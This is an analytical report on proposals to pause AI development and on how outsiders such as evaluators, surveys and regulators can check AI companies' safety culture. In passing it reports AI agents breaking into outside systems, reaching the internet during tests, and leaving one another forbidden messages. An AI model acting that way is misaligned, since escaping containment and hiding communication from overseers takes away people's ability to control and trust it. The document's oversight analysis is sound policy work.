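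One difficulty with a pause is how to end it. Stein-Perlman argues that researchers have no way to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and are unlikely to find one soon. A six-month pause could therefore end with as much uncertainty as it began with, and a pause conditional on such evidence could last for decades. Advocates of a pause can reply that this describes the danger accurately, and that a company that cannot say what would make resuming safe can hardly know that continuing is safe.

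### What Anthropic said in June 2026

In a report published on 4 June, which Tastan Sevinc quotes, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". It added that if there were a way to verify compliance, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier did the same. Some news outlets reported the next day that Anthropic had called for a pause, which overstated its position.

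Anthropic asked for a way to pause AI development and predicted what it would do if everyone paused. It did not propose a date or promise to stop alone. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns of risks* (2026), the company argued that a pause by one developer would change who was in the lead but accomplish much less than a joint one. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in several countries to take part, along with rules for what starts it, what ends it and who supervises it. Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) also quotes the company saying that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing".

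In January, Amodei agreed with Demis Hassabis that he would favour a pause if every competitor took part. By November, he was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. The two statements are compatible if in November he meant a pause that China did not join, but the last two reasons would apply even if China joined. Mowshowitz has asked him to say plainly whether a universal pause would be desirable.

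### China and verification

Amodei wants the United States to extend its lead over China during the next three to five years, mainly by restricting chips, and to negotiate from that position. The New Indian Express sees a tension between slowing down and pulling further ahead. It describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the country behind may sprint while the leader pauses. In the model, that country stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, showing Beijing evidence of dangerous incidents could matter more than restricting chips, though the restrictions would still slow a rival who can't be persuaded.

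Any agreement to pause would need inspection. The 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which other countries could not reliably detect from a distance. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre training a new model looks from outside much like one running existing models for customers. Anthropic made the same comparison with arms control in June and concluded that training is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

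A speed limit is even harder to verify than a pause, though opponents of a pause often treat verification as decisive. Inspectors enforcing either one would have to establish whether anyone was carrying out a large training run, but for a speed limit they would also have to measure how quickly each new model improved on the last. In *ModelTalk*, Lambert, Sun and Schneider discuss Lambert's view that nobody can measure the frontier, though Lambert still prefers pacing to a pause. Verification of either arrangement would probably have to start with advanced chips, because their production is much harder to hide than their use.

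### Antitrust law

American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, and a joint promise to delay new models might count as one, so Amodei wants a government waiver. The Indian Express reported that Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption or new laws before they start. David Sacks, a technology investor and frequent critic of Amodei, argued that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is for companies to agree not to build it.

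Without a waiver, each company can still publicly adopt a safety standard, keep to it, and delay its own models. The legal risk is greatest when companies agree on timing. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the proposed coordination "a cartel by any other name". Gomez has a commercial interest in looser rules, but his concern is fair because a limit chosen by the leading companies could also protect their lead. Karpf also asks why the industry should police itself at all. Rules set by a legislature would address both objections better than a waiver.

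### Computing power during a pause

Companies could keep buying chips and improving their methods during a pause on large training runs. Suppose the computing power available for one run grows fourfold each year and better methods triple what each unit of computing power achieves, for a combined twelvefold gain a year. After an 18-month pause, the first new run could be about 42 times as effective as the last run before the pause (12 to the power of 1.5). The world would have had more time to prepare, but it would face a much larger jump in capability.

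The effect of a pause depends heavily on its design. If the size of training runs were permanently capped, only the methods would improve, by a factor of three each year. Progress that would have taken two years would then take about four and a half, without a sudden jump at the end. A pause that also halted research into better methods would reduce the jump from 42-fold to eightfold, but it would be much harder to enforce. With these growth rates, a cap that regulators raise gradually looks safer than a complete stop followed by a full restart.

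### The benefits people would lose

Delaying AI development would mean more deaths if AI would otherwise have cured diseases sooner. But Rodriguez points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Businesses and scientists have barely begun to use what these models can do. A pause would therefore lose only the benefits that better models would have added to what current ones will achieve. That loss may still be very large in medicine, and it grows with every year of a pause, so it is a stronger argument against an indefinite pause than against a short one.

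### Shutting unsafe companies

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, rejects a general slowdown and thinks unsafe labs should be shut down and held liable. He has also accused AI companies of stressing danger because they planned to sell security products, asking what better way there was "to create demand than to create a problem". Parekh (2026) agrees with Huang and, in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, counts him as the main dissenter among industry leaders. Nvidia would lose sales in a pause, but Huang's proposal has the merit of placing the burden on whoever causes the danger.

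Huang's standard is also stricter than it sounds. By September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all admitted that their models had broken into outside systems, so a regulator that took Huang literally might have had to consider closing most of the leading American AI developers. That regulator would need a definition of "unsafe", access to the companies and the power to order a halt, which is much of what the supporters of engineering discipline want. Amodei also wants to keep companies liable, but says that liability can't ensure safety without regulation.

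### How governments responded

Within three days of Amodei's essay, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". China also dismissed the proposal, calling it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

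American policy has been less hostile to restraint than these remarks suggest. In June the administration asked companies to voluntarily submit their most capable models for government testing before release, and gave itself 30 days for a preliminary review. Parekh writes that in the same month the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. A state-imposed halt is therefore less far-fetched than its opponents imply, at least for models already on sale.

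On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on the industry to regulate itself. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline, a small version of the international coordination he had asked for.

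The Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections may bring stricter rules, and some lawmakers are discussing a dedicated Senate committee on AI. Trump still opposes broad restrictions. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national requirements and says safety standards should come first when they conflict with faster progress. No federal measure adopted by early December limits training runs, so companies still decide whether to start larger ones.

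## How can outsiders check a company's safety culture?

Outsiders can learn a lot about AI companies' published policies and, since 2026, something about their unreleased models, but much less about how managers decide. A few outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but they can only report what they find. Governments can demand internal documents, though they have barely begun to. No American law requires a company to get outside approval before starting a training run.

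| Instrument | What outsiders can learn | What stays hidden | Does it reach decisions to train? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Published policies, test results, survey answers | Whatever the company keeps private | Only through published rules |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Internal records and staff views | Customer data, legal advice, model architecture | The team can examine them but not block them |
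| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Internal chat, most staff conversations | They study the results of training |
| State laws | Frameworks, release reports, serious incidents | Most internal deliberation | No, mainly release and internal use |
| EU AI Act | Regulators can demand documents and test models | Much of what regulators learn | Notice of very large models, but no approval |
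| White House accord | Depends on the auditors | Standards are still to come | Unclear |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony under subpoena | Nearly everything, unless it brings a case | Only if consumers may have been misled or harmed |

### Grades from public documents

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the 2023 pause letter, grades AI companies twice a year. For the fourth edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), its staff collected evidence from public documents and a 35-question survey up to 3 June. The Index has 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, graded the domains they knew best and decided for themselves how much to weight each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

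| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C− | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
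| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The leading companies' grades have improved since the first edition in 2024, when Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The latest changes are harder to interpret because OpenAI missed a C+ by only 0.02 points, in an edition that added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

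Critics commonly object that the Index rewards disclosure and Western corporate habits, and they are largely right about disclosure. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and companies earn credit for answering the institute's own survey and endorsing its 2025 statement on superintelligence. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered the survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition. xAI did not answer in 2026, and its grade fell to F. A reader can't easily tell how much of that drop came from xAI becoming less careful and how much from it disclosing less.

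The part about Western habits is weaker. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have no published safety framework, and they work under a government that relies less on voluntary publication. The institute gives its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation to allow for this. But the American company xAI and the French company Mistral both scored below Z.ai and Alibaba.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and may undervalue safety culture because it is hard to measure. For example, reviewers for the 2026 edition of its ratings placed OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence up to 3 June. By then, OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another forbidden messages for three weeks, and a team at the company knew about the messages.

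The survey can still uncover useful facts. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad internal use, which is direct evidence of the order in which a company does things. Few public documents provide such evidence.

### METR's six staff at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access inside an AI company. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff may talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

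Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models from the six independent evaluators. It worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work with its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share details when the stakes justify it. The six also keep their work from METR colleagues who are on other Anthropic projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

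METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report, needs approval to publish.

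These terms would let METR investigate safety culture properly. For instance, it could compare what staff wrote before a decision with what the company later said about it. The August investigation at OpenAI had no such mandate.

METR is fairly independent financially. It relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies, though it accepts free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive losing one company's favour, but it would lose its access to that company. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and CNA reports that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication.

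Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says the six will spend most of their capacity "just keeping up". Anthropic's own search for break-ins covered about 481 million transcripts. Six people reading one a minute each, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost 670 years to read them all. They will have to sample the transcripts or rely on AI to read them.

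### The bank-examiner comparison

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the government, have a legal right to the bank's records, and belong to agencies that can order a bank to change. METR's team can only publish, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

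Even examiners with legal power can fail to get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix its problems. An evaluator with excellent access but no power to stop anything depends even more on managers to take warnings seriously.

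### What METR found about Anthropic's speed

METR's most revealing findings so far come from a separate project on how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks, from August to October, studying internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

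The difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report matters more for safety culture. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as large but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was defensible but gave a calmer impression than the evidence behind it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

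In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its earlier review of the February report, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for drawing conclusions from a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. An outsider who had read only the public reports could hardly have made either criticism with confidence.

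Readers cannot check METR's work in turn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. This reason is plausible, since a description of how to accelerate AI research could be dangerous, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that they make METR's work harder to check. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

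### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz sets out the terms of these agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
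| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first, with a study of monitoring still under negotiation |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

All four tasks are worthwhile, and three directly examine training or its effects. But Mowshowitz points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR could find misbehaviour in a training run without learning who approved the run or what they knew at the time.

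The assessors will also find it hard to hear from staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo's team without prior approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. The rule keeps rumours out of reports, but it also gives management a say in which staff accounts of its conduct are published.

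Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack and knows how such access works, though he may have a grievance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

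Apollo has better terms than outside evaluators had in the summer, and it can now explain how redactions affect its conclusions. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they wrote a 61-page report for the company but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose redactions.

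Google and Meta have allowed outsiders less access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in early 2026 in which both companies, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Evaluators can learn something about the models from this access, but little about the people who decide what to do with them.

### State and European law

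California's SB 53 places its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. In its published framework, a company must explain how it reviews risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but the law doesn't require the same for the decision to train one.

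California's definition of a critical incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so lawyers could argue about whether California required a report.

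New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic's revenue exceeds that amount every 15 minutes, so public embarrassment would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which will start in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could read the records behind a company's published claims. But if the audit only tests whether a company follows its own framework, the company can make the audit easier to pass by loosening the framework.

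The European Union comes closest to supervising training. Its AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10²⁵ operations in training. Regulators may therefore hear about a model before it is finished, but the developer doesn't need permission to continue. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to test models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover (about 11 days of revenue), according to The Next Web.

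Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers testing before release. If they are right, European law would not cover the testing in which the companies' agents broke into other systems.

### The accord and the American investigations

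Under the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, Reuters reported. Because the companies will choose auditors before it is settled what to audit, a company could pick a firm whose view of the job suits it.

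According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its four assessors support its commitments under the accord, which it describes as independent assessments of its safety controls. Such an assessment could cover the security of a training run but not whether the run should go ahead.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can compel companies to produce evidence. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Its staff could read what managers wrote at the time, which almost no other outsider can. But the Commission investigates whether a company misled or harmed consumers, so a reckless training run that broke no public promise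 and hurt no customer might fall outside the inquiry. The public will also see little of the evidence unless the Commission brings a case.

California has gone further and sued OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and that an "internal culture" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety is to blame. OpenAI can contest these allegations. If the case goes ahead, both sides will normally exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. That evidence could show why OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue in June.

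### Do culture surveys predict accidents?

In late 2004, managers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City hired a consultancy, Telos, to ask workers about safety. More than 1,000 answered, and many said they feared dying at work. Telos delivered its findings in January 2005. On 23 March, an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people. Workers had reported the danger in the survey, but management did not act on it quickly enough.

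Texas City was an unusually clear case. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, combined many studies and found a moderate link between a team's safety climate, meaning its members' shared view of how much safety matters, and its accidents and injuries. The correlation was about −0.39, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Part of this link may arise because people think less of their employer's safety after somebody gets hurt. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, found that injuries predicted an organisation's later safety climate better than climate predicted later injuries.

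In the nuclear industry, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) compared staff surveys from 63 American sites with the plants' safety performance. Sites with better survey scores tended to perform better at the time, but the scores were less closely related to performance the following year. The study does not show that surveys can predict catastrophes, which are too rare to test in this way. Rates of ordinary injuries are a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. Before the explosion at its Texas City refinery, BP had taken its low injury rate as a sign that the refinery was safe from such accidents.

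Researchers could not validate a culture score for AI companies in the same way. The AI Safety Index covers only nine companies, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual test. Detecting a link as strong as the one Christian and colleagues found would take about 26 companies. Comparing teams within each company would be more practical. Researchers could use events that happen often enough to count, such as agents escaping their test environments, or measure the time between an alert and a decision to stop.

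An outside body would have to run the staff survey, ask every company the same questions and publish the response rates. Otherwise management could choose flattering questions or survey only satisfied teams. Results by team would be especially useful, because a good company average can hide a frightened group of engineers. Members of very small teams would need protection from being identified.

### Confidential reports and peer review

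On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The US aviation regulator responded by setting up a confidential reporting system. In 1976 it handed the system to NASA because pilots did not trust a regulator that could punish them.

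NASA removes the names from each aviation safety report it receives and warns others about hazards they may face. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the person reports them within ten days and they involved no crime or accident. NASA's system therefore collects reports of mistakes that no inspector saw.

AI companies could have used something similar in 2026. OpenAI staff saw agents reach the internet in May, but Anthropic did not search its own tests until late July. With a prompt anonymous warning, Anthropic might have started two months sooner.

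The operator of a reporting system for AI would have to accept reports of strange model behaviour as well as human error, and would need the technical skill to judge which were urgent. It would struggle to keep companies anonymous, because there are so few and a description of a model may identify its maker. Staff would need legal protection from dismissal for sharing confidential details with the operator, and most current law does not provide it.

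After the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. It sends teams to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other plants, who are harder to fool than a generalist auditor. The institute keeps its detailed reports confidential, but it tells the utilities' chief executives how their plants compare, so a bad review hurts a chief executive's standing among peers. It also costs the utility money, because the industry's insurer takes the ratings into account.

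Peer reviewers have also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to contain the pressure. Neither the industry's reviewers nor the government's inspectors had caught it.

The utilities cooperated partly because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and because most did not compete for customers. AI companies face the same shared risk, but they do compete for customers. They could still review one another's containment and incident response without revealing much of commercial value, ideally with a regulator ready to act when a company ignored its peers. Reviewing a decision to start a training run would be much harder, because a company would be very reluctant to show a rival its plan for the next model.
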